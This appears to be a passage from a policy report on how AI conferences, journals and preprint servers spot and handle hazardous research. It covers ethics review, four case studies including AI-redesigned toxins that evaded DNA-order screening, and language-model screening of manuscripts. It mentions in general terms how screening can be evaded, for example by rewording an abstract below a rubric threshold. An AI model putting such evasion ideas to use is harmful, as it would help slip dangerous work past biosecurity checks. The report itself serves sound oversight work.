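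Authors who study the security of AI systems must describe the attacker they assume and how general and practical the attack is. Reviewers need this information to judge the hazard, but it is equally useful to a reader who wants to carry out the attack. Authors who test a live AI service must also consider the burden and risks to the company and its other users, and they may need to justify breaking the company's terms of service.

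### What reviewers notice and what they know

At both kinds of conference, the ethics specialists mostly see papers that a technical reviewer has flagged. In 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent this step is by sending 882 papers to two independent committees. Members of one committee flagged 23 papers and members of the other flagged 22, but both committees flagged only three of the same papers. For the other 39, whether a paper received an ethics review depended on which committee read it.

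Many of the 2021 flags were unnecessary, so this low agreement does not mean that each committee missed about 20 dangerous papers. But reviewers did miss some papers that the organisers thought deserved an ethics review. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, as well as papers that used withdrawn datasets. They could do this because they already knew what to look for, and the same search would not have found the gene-therapy model.

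Reviewers at NeurIPS don't have to read supplementary material, which may include the code. NeurIPS warns them that nobody has vetted submitted code, but the warning is about harm to the reviewer's own computer. A technical reviewer of the gene-therapy paper would mainly want to know whether the model outperformed earlier ones, and someone trained in machine learning could judge that without knowing that the method might also work on a harmful virus.

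Even a flagged paper may not reach a reviewer who understands the danger. Of the 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, 47 in inappropriate applications and 34 in privacy and security. The list of specialities did not include biology, chemistry or weapons. NeurIPS's 2026 call requires no specific qualifications, though the sign-up form may ask about them. With 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, the conference may well have had a few biosecurity specialists, but someone would have had to assign them the relevant papers.

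Ethics reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2021, one reviewer found an ethical issue and the other didn't in 26% of papers with two ethics reviews. Both found no issue in about 35%. Reviewers also found it hard to judge a paper without reading all of it, and they had little time to do so. A biosecurity specialist would need at least as much time as an ethics reviewer to judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

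### Preprints during review

All of these conferences let authors make a paper public before review ends. NeurIPS does not reject papers for having a preprint, and wants authors to have a way to date their work and share it quickly. USENIX lets authors post preprints, give talks and publicly disclose flaws during review. IEEE had a similar rule on preprints for its 2025 symposium and named arXiv as a suitable place to post them.

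A hazardous paper may already be public when a conference rejects it. The rejection still affects the authors' careers, the attention the paper gets and any code they have not yet released.

NeurIPS forbids technical reviewers from trying to identify a paper's authors, for instance by searching arXiv, and ethics reviews generally follow the same anonymous process. As a result, an ethics reviewer may recommend withholding part of a method without knowing that it has been public for weeks. The programme chairs could check, but no published NeurIPS rule requires them to.

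Conferences could ask authors to delay the preprint until the review is over, but this would hold up thousands of harmless papers to catch a few hazardous ones. Delaying only flagged papers would hold up far fewer harmless ones, but it would often come too late, because authors can post a paper before reviewers flag it. USENIX's disclosure rule partly avoids this problem, since authors have to contact those responsible for a flaw before they submit the paper.

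## What publishers did with AI papers already known to be hazardous

Publishers responded differently to four AI papers whose dangers became public knowledge. One journal cut details from a paper on toxic molecules. *Science* wanted more detail about AI-redesigned toxins, and let a non-profit decide who could see the most sensitive parts. bioRxiv posted a paper on AI-designed viruses, and a Springer Nature book series rejected one on recognising criminals by their faces. No public evidence shows that the venue was the first to notice the hazard in any of the four cases.

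| Paper | Who first saw the hazard | First public or semi-public appearance | Material held back | What the venue required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules (2022) | Organisers of a security conference | A talk at that conference | Chemical structures and details of the method | Further cuts |
| AI-redesigned toxins (2025) | The authors | A preprint in December 2024 | Designed sequences, screening results and code | More detail, which the authors supplied through managed access |
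| Virus genomes (2025) | The authors | A preprint on bioRxiv | Some viruses, left out of the model's training data | Nothing that is publicly known |
| Criminality from faces (2020) | Critics of a press release | The press release | The whole paper | Rejection |

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses AI to look for new medicines. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to its 2021 conference to speak about how such technology could be misused. The company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but its researchers wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". The company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces their article in a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

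To prepare the talk, the researchers had their model search for toxic molecules, which it normally avoided. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their criteria. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The team didn't make any of them, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right.

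*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work as a three-page comment in March 2022. The authors had left out some details of the method and, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the chemical structures. Peer reviewers could see the missing method details, so they could check the work more thoroughly than readers. The journal named two reviewers, one a specialist in computational drug design and the other in AI ethics. Few of the conference papers discussed in the previous section would have had reviewers from both fields.

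The Spiez Laboratory checked the manuscript for hazards and approved it before submission. The editor and reviewers then removed further details that the authors had been willing to publish. Ekins says they "censored" the manuscript. Spiez had the right expertise but wasn't fully independent, since it had asked for the talk and one of its scientists was an author, though he contributed in a personal capacity. The journal's cuts are therefore better evidence of an outside check. This is the only one of the four cases in which a venue is known to have removed hazardous detail, but what it removed doesn't appear to be public.

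The process took five months, and the journal mistakenly released the article before telling the authors. This would be a minor annoyance with most papers, but when a paper is hazardous, its authors may want to warn officials first or have someone ready to answer questions.

The cuts offered limited protection. The authors acknowledged that similar software was freely available, and anyone who read the article learned that the idea worked. However, publication also alerted people who could act on the problem. Ekins lists contacts with the White House that same month, and later with US defence officials and the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. The FBI also telephoned. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from King's College London, another author's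 university, calls the paper a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. Ekins still asks whether the work should have been published at all, and recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting such a project.

### AI-redesigned toxins and the reviewers at *Science*

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether openly available AI tools could redesign known toxins to evade the software DNA companies use to screen orders, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that the tools could. Using only computers, the team later tested more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins.

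The team at first told only a few people. Horvitz recalls that a White House biosecurity official advised him at a workshop that October not to distribute the early paper, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The team worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others for ten months to improve the screening software. Around July 2024 they told the industry's international consortium about the flaw and the fixes. Security conferences expect researchers to follow much the same order when a flaw can be fixed.

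*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, followed on bioRxiv in December 2024. It disclosed that some screening tools had not reliably caught the redesigned sequences, and that after the fixes, the tools caught an average of 97% of the sequences most likely to work like the originals. The weakness was therefore public ten months before *Science* published the study, and so was the fact that a small share of the designs still got through. But the preprint left out much of the supporting data.

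The experts who reviewed the preprint disagreed about how much it should disclose. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the reviews, said at an April 2025 workshop that each expert's opinion reflected their own tolerance for risk (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). The most cautious experts had the most influence, he added, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted shared terms and clearer norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

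Nick Sofroniew, another speaker, had found agreement much easier to reach. His company, EvolutionaryScale, had asked outside experts to assess one of its protein models before release. He thought they might have agreed because the company told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. A journal could easily give its reviewers the same instruction, but they might then overlook a danger still a few years away.

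The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz says only that the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. The authors then proposed managed access, and the editors accepted it. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025 with a good deal of information that the preprint lacked.

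The journal therefore did little to discover the hazard, but its demand for reproducible work led to a better arrangement than the authors had first offered. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, to the team's knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before. No government agency would vet readers in the H5N1 dispute, but this time a non-profit was willing to do it, with funding from Microsoft.

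### How IBBIS decides who sees the material

Anyone who wants the restricted material must tell the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, describes three tiers. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds whether the screening tools caught each one, and the third contains the code. The authors sorted the material by how much each part might help someone who wanted to do harm. They also compared that help with what such a person could already do using public tools, which allowed them to publish more of the paper openly.

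IBBIS expects to approve most applicants. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Those it turns down receive a list of reasons and can reply, which is more than arXiv offers authors whose appeals fail. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

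IBBIS, not Microsoft or *Science*, decides on individual requests, but it isn't wholly separate from the study. Alexanian is an author, Microsoft gave IBBIS the endowment that pays for the programme, and several other authors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. A scientist who suspected that the fixes worked less well than reported would have to request the data from an organisation that had helped write the paper. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated a critic unfairly, but a committee with no ties to the authors would be easier to trust.

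### Replication under managed access

Managed access supports replication better than redaction does. Vetted scientists can rerun the analysis, find errors and use the data to build better screening software. A similar arrangement might have let other scientists test antitoxins against the toxin described in the redacted 2013 botulinum papers.

Even partial disclosure can persuade people. In January 2025, when only the preprint was available, Alexanian spoke to scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design. They found the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little data.

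However, if a critic replicating the study this way finds a mistake, the non-disclosure terms could prevent them from publishing the data that show it, and other readers would have to decide whom to believe. The terms would need to let critics publish their conclusions and share the evidence with other approved users.

The files also don't show whether the redesigned toxins would work. Arturo Casadevall, the microbiologist who praised the botulinum redaction, told Michigan Public that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them. At the National Academies workshop, Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested doing risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities. Without such tests, approved users can confirm that the software missed certain sequences but not that those sequences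 are dangerous.

Access may also be harder for scientists at small or little-known institutions. Employment at a famous university is easy to verify but doesn't prove that someone is harmless. Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors who accepted the arrangement, said at the same workshop that researchers with fewer resources could help design such rules.

### The cost of keeping a vault open

The Microsoft endowment is meant to pay for storing the material and vetting applicants forever. Horvitz modelled it on a long-running Stanford study of AI that has its own endowment. Very few authors could arrange anything like it. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the workshop that managed access would be expensive and that independent academics and small start-ups couldn't afford it. She thought government funders should help, and that access rules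 would have to fit journals' policies.

NTI's later, more general plan, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), recommends stricter limits on access to riskier tools, balanced against fair access for legitimate users. Its recommendations are for funders, model developers and hosting services, which makes sense because they can restrict a model before its authors write a paper. But a journal that receives a hazardous manuscript from a team with no funder still needs somewhere to send the data.

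The arrangement at *Science* also took a long time. Wittmann says the main screening platforms had a fix within a week or two, and the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. He hopes other teams can now follow this example and move faster, and IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with other people who hold sensitive data.

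Wider use of managed access would increase IBBIS's workload. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months because AI tools keep improving. Each repeat could add another restricted collection, and someone would have to decide when the older ones were safe to release. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, says people increasingly see managed access as a way to handle publications containing dual-use information. If many journals adopt it, a few small organisations could face a backlog like the one arXiv's moderators have now.

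### What a leak would cost

Every approved user who receives the files is another person who could lose them, share them or have them stolen. A non-disclosure agreement may discourage carelessness and gives IBBIS grounds for complaint, but it can't undo a leak. The tiers help by letting IBBIS give applicants only what they need.

A host can also let people use software online without downloading it. Developers of biological models can already choose anything from releasing everything to allowing only online queries, and Ekins recommends controlled online access for generative AI in chemistry. Online access works less well for someone building a new screening tool, who probably needs the sequences themselves.

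The damage from a leak depends on what people can already do without the files. The Microsoft team had used open-source tools, and Jacob Beal, a co-author who works on screening software, reasoned that there was little point in hiding the work from anyone who could repeat it within a few hours. A leak would mainly save less capable people some effort. By the same reasoning, the restrictions offer only modest protection, though they are still worth having if they place little burden on legitimate scientists. Managed access would matter much more for a model that nobody outside its developer could reproduce, but a single leak could undo all of its protection.

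### Virus genomes on bioRxiv

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted a paper on bioRxiv about designing complete virus genomes with AI. They used Evo, a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

*ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect biological threats made with AI, describes these as the first viable genomes generated entirely by AI. Five months earlier, a National Academies report had concluded that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. The report was arguably still right about designs from scratch, because the new genomes closely resembled natural ones, but it would have been a badly outdated guide to how dangerous the next manuscript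 might be.

The new viruses can't infect people, but a similar method might one day work for viruses that can. The gene-therapy model in earlier sections raises the same concern. The authors' main safeguards applied more to the research than to the manuscript. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. For the experiments, the authors chose a phage that scientists have studied for decades and a harmless strain of bacteria.

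EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its ESM-3 model, and Sofroniew said that the model became worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus would thrive. Vaccine developers need to do the same tasks. Leaving out data also isn't permanent protection, because anyone who can download a model's weights can try to train the model further on the missing data.

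DNA companies might still catch a dangerous order. *ADAPT* says existing screening methods can detect the phage genomes because they are so similar to natural ones. However, *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that screening against lists will probably miss AI-generated agents over time. DNA screening may therefore become less reliable for preprint servers that depend on it to stop misuse.

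There appears to be no public account of bioRxiv, or later a journal, asking for further safeguards. Such requests may have gone unreported, since bioRxiv doesn't publish its discussions with authors. openRxiv's statement about expert screening of computational work came a year later. The screeners could have asked for a vaguer description or fewer sequences. But they couldn't change the most important safeguard, the choice of training data, which Evo's developers had made long before the manuscript reached bioRxiv.

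### The paper on criminality and faces

The fourth paper posed a social danger, and the public learned of it from a press release. On 5 May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two of its professors and a doctoral student had developed software to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. The university claimed the software was 80% accurate and had no racial bias, and said the research would appear in a Springer Nature book series. It presented the software as a tool for police.

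People quickly objected online. The university took down the announcement at the researchers' request and said they were revising the paper to address the concerns. In late June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish the paper, and more than 1,000 academics and other experts signed it. The signers argued that criminal records reflect the decisions of police and courts. Software trained on such records may learn who gets arrested and convicted rather than who commits crimes.

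Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper. The authors had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings the company was due to publish. According to the publisher, the series editor decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject it and told the authors on 22 June, around the time the letter appeared.

The rejection therefore came several weeks after the first public protest but before the open letter, so the letter does not explain it. The authors had seen the criticism in May, and the reviewers or editor may have too. Springer Nature kept the reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether protest influenced the decision, or whether the reviewers objected to possible misuse or only to bad science. There isn't enough evidence to attribute the rejection to hazard screening.

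A similar paper had passed peer review at another Springer Nature journal. In January 2020 the *Journal of Big Data* published a study on detecting criminal tendencies from facial images. Its authors retracted it that summer because they had not obtained ethics approval. Whether such a paper was published seems to have depended a good deal on which editor and reviewers received it.

Unlike the two toxin papers, the Harrisburg paper was dangerous largely because its claims were probably false. A police force that believed them could have stopped or questioned innocent people. Managed access would have been pointless, since the remedy for a bad method is to show that it doesn't work. Ordinary peer review is well suited to that, as long as the reviewers understand where the data came from.

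### Who raised the alarm

The authors told the venue about the hazard in two of the four cases, and in the phage genome case they chose safeguards without any known request. Outsiders raised the alarm about the Harrisburg paper. Publishers may have noticed hazards in other AI papers and dealt with them privately, but in the cases we know about, they mostly responded to a danger that someone else had pointed out.

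The papers on toxic molecules and redesigned toxins probably make authors look more vigilant than they are. Both were written as warnings, so their authors could hardly have missed the danger. The teams that most need an outside check are those building something useful who have never thought about how others could misuse it. Some of them will never send their work to an editor. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and simply post their models online.

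Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had published models that predict toxicity, and in 2021 it posted a paper about its molecule generator on ChemRxiv, a preprint server for chemistry. Its researchers say they had never considered misuse until they received an invitation from the Spiez Laboratory, whose staff worked on weapons threats. If any editor, reviewer or moderator had raised the possibility earlier, it evidently made no impression on them.

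## Automated screening of manuscripts for hazards

In most of the checks described so far, a specialist sees a hazardous manuscript only if someone else has noticed a problem first. Software can screen every submission. Researchers have tested programs that flag potentially dangerous biology papers for human review and can sort tens of thousands of abstracts. But in the largest published test, experts did not check the flags at scale, and the criteria would miss most AI hazards. No preprint server or publisher appears to have announced that it uses a language model to screen for hazards.

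### Keywords first, then a language model

A two-stage screen begins with a keyword filter, a program that searches each manuscript for words on a fixed list, such as the names of dangerous microbes. The filter needs very little computing power and removes most papers from further screening. A language model then reads the remaining papers and scores each one against a rubric, a written set of criteria with scoring instructions. People decide what to do with papers that score above a chosen threshold.

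The microbiology journals' software does only the keyword search. A list of words can't distinguish a paper on making anthrax more lethal from a history of an anthrax outbreak, but a language model usually can. However, the model checks only the papers that the keyword search flags. If the search catches 95% of hazardous papers and the model recognises 95% of those, the two together catch about 90%, and even a perfect model couldn't raise that above 95%.

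AI developers have used the same design to keep hazardous biology out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compiled a list of 6,178 terms from biology papers related to biological threats. A small language model then reviewed any document with at least two of the terms, which was fewer than 10% of the training documents. In tests, the keyword list flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share would be much lower on a preprint server, where target documents would be rarer than in the broader test, in which they made up more than a third of the documents.

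A developer who wrongly discards a harmless document loses very little, but a server that wrongly holds a paper delays someone's work. Skipping the second stage can do more damage. According to Higher Ed Dive, four US agencies told a court that they had used keyword lists to choose which research grants to cancel, rather than assess each grant individually. NIH cut at least $2.6 million from projects that used the phrase "structural racism". Those lists were unrelated to safety, but an understaffed server could easily start using a hazard list the same way.

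### A screen of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, ran a two-stage screen on the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints that bioRxiv posted in 2024 and 2025. They took their keywords from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and from the Australia Group's control list.

| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Preprints in the dataset | 52,713 |
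| Passed the keyword filter | 2,361 (4.5%) |
| Went to the language model (the most recent) | 1,000 |
| Received at least one flag | 232 |
| Received a flag on a DURC criterion | 114 |
| Received a flag on a pandemic-pathogen criterion | 142 |
| Received a flag on a technical-detail criterion | 53 |

The rubric had 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), and three covered pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. The researchers devised the other five, which they call governance criteria, to find practical details such as infectious doses or production methods. Some papers received more than one kind of flag, and 13 received all three.

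The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored each paper from 0 to 5 on every criterion. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time in case the order affected the scores. A paper received a flag if its average on any criterion was at least 3. The most common DURC flags were for changing which species a microbe can infect (3.5% of papers) and which tissues it infects (3.1%).

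If the 1,361 papers that the model didn't score were similar, the full screen would have flagged about 550 papers, or 1% of the dataset. That is about 23 a month, few enough for a small team to examine. bioRxiv's own screeners had let all of these papers through, but not necessarily by mistake. Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag doesn't make a paper dangerous or its authors negligent. One flagged paper examined how a bat coronavirus infects cells, which is useful to know when preparing for the next pandemic.

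The instructions also encouraged the model to flag generously. The model could count "contextual" evidence, meaning that an experiment's design implied a concern the authors hadn't stated. One worked example is a paper that compared how well different strains of H5N1 flu spread among hamsters. The paper gets a 3 for deliberate enhancement of a pathogen, enough for a flag, although it seems only to have compared existing strains.

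GPT-4.1 flagged 114 of its 1,000 papers (11%) on DURC criteria, whereas NIH had classed only about 1% of its own projects on listed microbes and toxins as DURC. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the two sets of research differ, but experts applying the official definition would probably have flagged far fewer papers.

### How consistent the scores were

To find out whether the model would score the same paper in the same way each time, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

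$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the three runs, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The researchers used a version for ordered scales, in which scores of 1 and 5 count as a bigger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2. By convention, conclusions are reliable if alpha is at least 0.80, and 0.67 is the minimum for exploratory work.

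GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80 on any of the 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues count eight on which it reached 0.67, although one of these was 0.668 before rounding. The two lowest values were 0.33, for details of how to make or obtain a dangerous agent, and 0.40, for details relevant to turning an agent into a weapon. It is particularly important for a hazard screener to notice both kinds of detail. The researchers also tested gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and it reached 0.80 on two criteria. The paper's summary says this model reached 0.67 on ten criteria, but the table lists only five.

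Alpha measures only how consistently a model scores the same paper. A model that misread the same papers in the same way every time would also have a high alpha. The two models' scores differed widely, averaging 1.162 for GPT-4.1 and 0.19 for gpt-oss on papers that had passed the keyword filter. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. Their charts show that GPT-4.1 gave most papers a zero on most criteria, which is hard to reconcile with an average above 1. Still, a server that used the same threshold with both models could get two very different lists of flagged papers, and would need expert judgements to decide which to trust.

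The paper also labels the criteria inconsistently. The fourth DURC criterion is altered host range in the definitions and instructions, but enhanced transmissibility in the table of alpha values. The sixth changes from altered tissue tropism (which tissues a microbe infects) to immune evasion. Weaponisation is the eighth criterion in one list and the ninth in the other, so its alpha could be 0.53 or 0.67. The instructions are probably the better guide, since the model received those, but readers can't be sure which hazards it scored consistently.

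### What the screen could not see

The model read only titles and abstracts, not the methods, supplementary files or code, which usually contain the details that matter most for misuse. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people have not validated their screen on a large scale. They plan to extend it to full texts and to compare its scores with those of experts.

The keyword filter has a more basic weakness for AI papers. The researchers describe a list of agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, but the list they print contains only microbes, toxins and chemicals. It doesn't include the viruses that doctors normally use to deliver gene therapy. The filter would therefore discard the paper on redesigning such a virus before it reached the language model, unless its abstract mentioned a listed microbe.

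A server could skip the keyword filter and have a language model read every abstract. This would take more computing time, but abstracts are short. It might not produce many extra flags, because 500 random bioRxiv papers that had failed the filter averaged a score of only 0.020. The rubric would still need a criterion that applied to the gene-therapy paper.

### Why arXiv papers scored almost zero

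The researchers also scored 500 random arXiv papers as a control, to check that the model gave low scores to papers outside the subject of the study. These papers averaged 0.001 out of 5. The researchers did not conclude that arXiv was safe, and the result wouldn't support that conclusion.

The rubric covers research on dangerous microbes and similar agents. A paper about an AI agent that breaks into computer networks would correctly score zero on all 17 criteria, however well the agent worked. A paper about a system that recognises people by their walk, or about a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, would also score zero.

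The sample was also too small to detect rare hazards. If one arXiv paper in 10,000 were seriously hazardous, a random sample of 500 would have about a 95% chance of containing none, so even screening with a perfect rubric would probably have found nothing.

The researchers also did not set the model a hard test, since they compared its scores with random ones, which average 2.5. A program that gave every paper a zero would also differ greatly from random scoring. The difference in scores between arXiv papers and papers that had passed the filter is better evidence that the model recognised relevant biology, but biologists could already recognise it.

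### The missing rubric for AI hazards

AI conferences' lists of ethical concerns would not work as hazard rubrics. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 review form, which lists six areas of concern. All six have close equivalents on the older NeurIPS list in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). Neither list includes weapons or cyber attacks. The categories help conference organisers find a suitable ethics reviewer, but a language model would also need criteria for telling mild hazards from severe ones.

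Parts of a rubric exist for some fields. Pannu and colleagues have listed the capabilities that make a biological AI model worrying. For chemistry, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes the category "dual use risks of predictive chemistry" and lists research on toxicity, flammability and some drug properties as concerns. A rubric for cyber attacks could borrow from security conferences and cover whether the attack works on systems in use, whether a fix is available and whether the authors have released the code.

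Language models may well be able to apply such a rubric once someone has written it. *CRC-Screen* (2026) used a panel of them to screen for hazardous DNA orders. Each model read the public description of a protein and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the protein needed a human expert's attention. The rubric placed ordinary structural proteins such as collagen at the bottom of the scale. The models could also use what they had learned about official lists of dangerous microbes and toxins.

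AI research has no list comparable to those for dangerous microbes. Officials can name a microbe and describe the experiments that would make it more dangerous, but there is no agreed point at which a general-purpose model becomes too capable to describe in public. A rubric that flagged every improvement in capability would flag much of machine learning, while one that flagged only stated harmful uses would miss a cheaper training method whose paper mentions no such use. AI researchers and security specialists would first have to agree on what to flag, even if better language models were available to do the screening.

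### Why most flags would be false alarms

Even with a good rubric, a screen for rare hazards will raise many false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server receives 30,000 papers a month, three of them hazardous, and that its screen catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In an average month, the screen will find 2.7 hazardous papers (3 × 0.9) and raise about 300 false alarms (29,997 × 0.01), so only about one flag in 112 will be right.

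In general, if $p$ is the share of papers that are hazardous, $s$ is the share of those that the screen catches and $f$ is the share of harmless papers that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flag is right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Because $p$ is so small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would improve the odds only from one in 112 to one in 101, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would improve them to about one in 12.

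| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Hazardous papers found | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 9,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1% | about 300 | 2.7 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | about 30 | 2.7 | 1 in 12 |

If a specialist needed half an hour for each flag, 300 false alarms would take 150 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, while 30 would take two days. A reviewer who had dismissed a hundred flags in a row might also dismiss the next one too quickly. But one hazardous manuscript in every 112 flagged is far better than the one in 10,000 that a reviewer would face without the screen. A server with a few good specialists might reasonably accept those odds.

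A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that, the developers would need to run about 3,000 harmless papers through the screen without a single false alarm. They would also need many truly hazardous papers to measure the detection rate, and those are hard to collect.

The bioRxiv study's estimated flag rate of 1% is close to the middle row of the table. If one bioRxiv paper in 10,000 were seriously hazardous, the dataset would contain about five such papers, compared with about 550 flags. Nobody knows the real share, which depends heavily on how strictly one defines a hazard.

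### Earlier tests and current products

In a much smaller test, an expert did label the papers. Ting, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*, trained simpler programs on 272 abstracts that a specialist had sorted by level of concern. The best programs detected about 90% of the papers that were at least potentially DURC. After some refinement, they wrongly flagged fewer than 30% of the others. That would save a journal editor a lot of reading if many of the submissions were on sensitive subjects, but on the invented server it could mean up to 9,000 false alarms a month, as in the first row of the table.

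The specialist's keywords were less useful than the researchers had expected. On a poster with the same title, Caswell, Ting and colleagues report that these words were not the strongest signs of dual use, and that the programs needed the surrounding words to limit false alarms. This may be because many of the keywords, such as "novel", "improve" and "increase", are common in harmless abstracts. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on a keyword list alone, even one written by an expert.

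More recent work has mostly tested language models on related tasks. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used automated grading to assess the laboratory instructions that language models produce. They concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. A manuscript screener would similarly have to judge whether instructions are relevant and complete.

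Publishers can already buy automated screening for problems other than hazards. Enago's *The Results of Manuscript Screening Using Gen AI* (2026) describes a product that uses language models and fixed rules to check an unnamed client's manuscripts. Enago, which sells the product, reports that it was 96% accurate and caught 86% of the problems that people had marked. One of the product's categories is "content sensitivity", but Enago describes its purpose as research integrity and does not mention hazards.

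High accuracy means little when hazardous papers are rare. On the hypothetical server, a program that passed every paper would be 99.99% accurate but would catch no hazardous ones. Server operators buying a hazard screen should ask how many hazardous papers it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

Preprint servers have so far focused on catching AI-written and mass-produced papers. According to infoDOCKET's *AI content is tainting preprints* (2025), which relays a report in *Nature*, arXiv estimated that it rejected about 2% of submissions for this reason. bioRxiv and medRxiv together turned away more than ten formulaic manuscripts a day.

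Daniel Greene, a biosecurity researcher, has argued in a forum comment that arXiv could do much to discourage the publication of dual-use biology. He thinks a server can manage to screen so many papers, and cites the microbiology journals as an example. But those journals have experienced specialists to examine what the software flags, and most of their papers are about microbes. arXiv would need to find such specialists for biology and for every other kind of hazard.

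### When a list of flagged papers becomes a guide

Greene has also asked whether teaching life scientists about dual-use risks might draw the attention of people who want to do harm. A list of flagged papers could do so more directly. Sharma and colleagues write that they are releasing their instructions, rubrics and annotated dataset so that others can check and improve the work. A person with bad intentions could use such a dataset to find papers sorted by type of danger, without reading thousands of abstracts. In their impact statement, Sharma and colleagues warn that people could misuse the tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, but they do not mention this possibility.

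This dataset probably adds little danger, because the abstracts were already public, anyone with access to a language model could repeat the screening, and many of the flags are likely to be false alarms. But a more accurate screen would produce a list more useful to an attacker, who would have good reason to steal a list of 33 papers that included nearly three dangerous ones.

A server that screened papers before posting them would have a more sensitive list, because the list would include manuscripts the public had never seen. The server would need to limit who could read the list. It would also need to decide whether to send unpublished papers to an outside company's language model, which it could avoid by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

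If a server publishes its rubric, an author who wants to avoid attention could score an abstract with the same instructions and reword it until the score falls below the threshold. Keeping the rubric secret would make this harder, but honest authors would not know what the server screens for. A server could publish the general criteria and keep the exact wording and threshold secret.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors declare dual-use content by ticking boxes, and that other people's filters could use the answers. This would help screeners if only the screeners could see the answers. If the answers appeared on the public page, they would show everyone which papers are the most sensitive.

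Researchers can also share a sensitive collection of papers without making it public. *Deep Ignorance* reports that an earlier team, which assembled 24,453 biology papers for a test of hazardous knowledge, requires people to apply for access and did not release its keyword list. A server could similarly restrict access to its flagged papers and publish only monthly totals for each type of hazard. Independent experts could then check a sample in confidence and measure how often the flags were right, which nobody has yet done for the bioRxiv study.

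## Whether outside screening can catch what internal review missed

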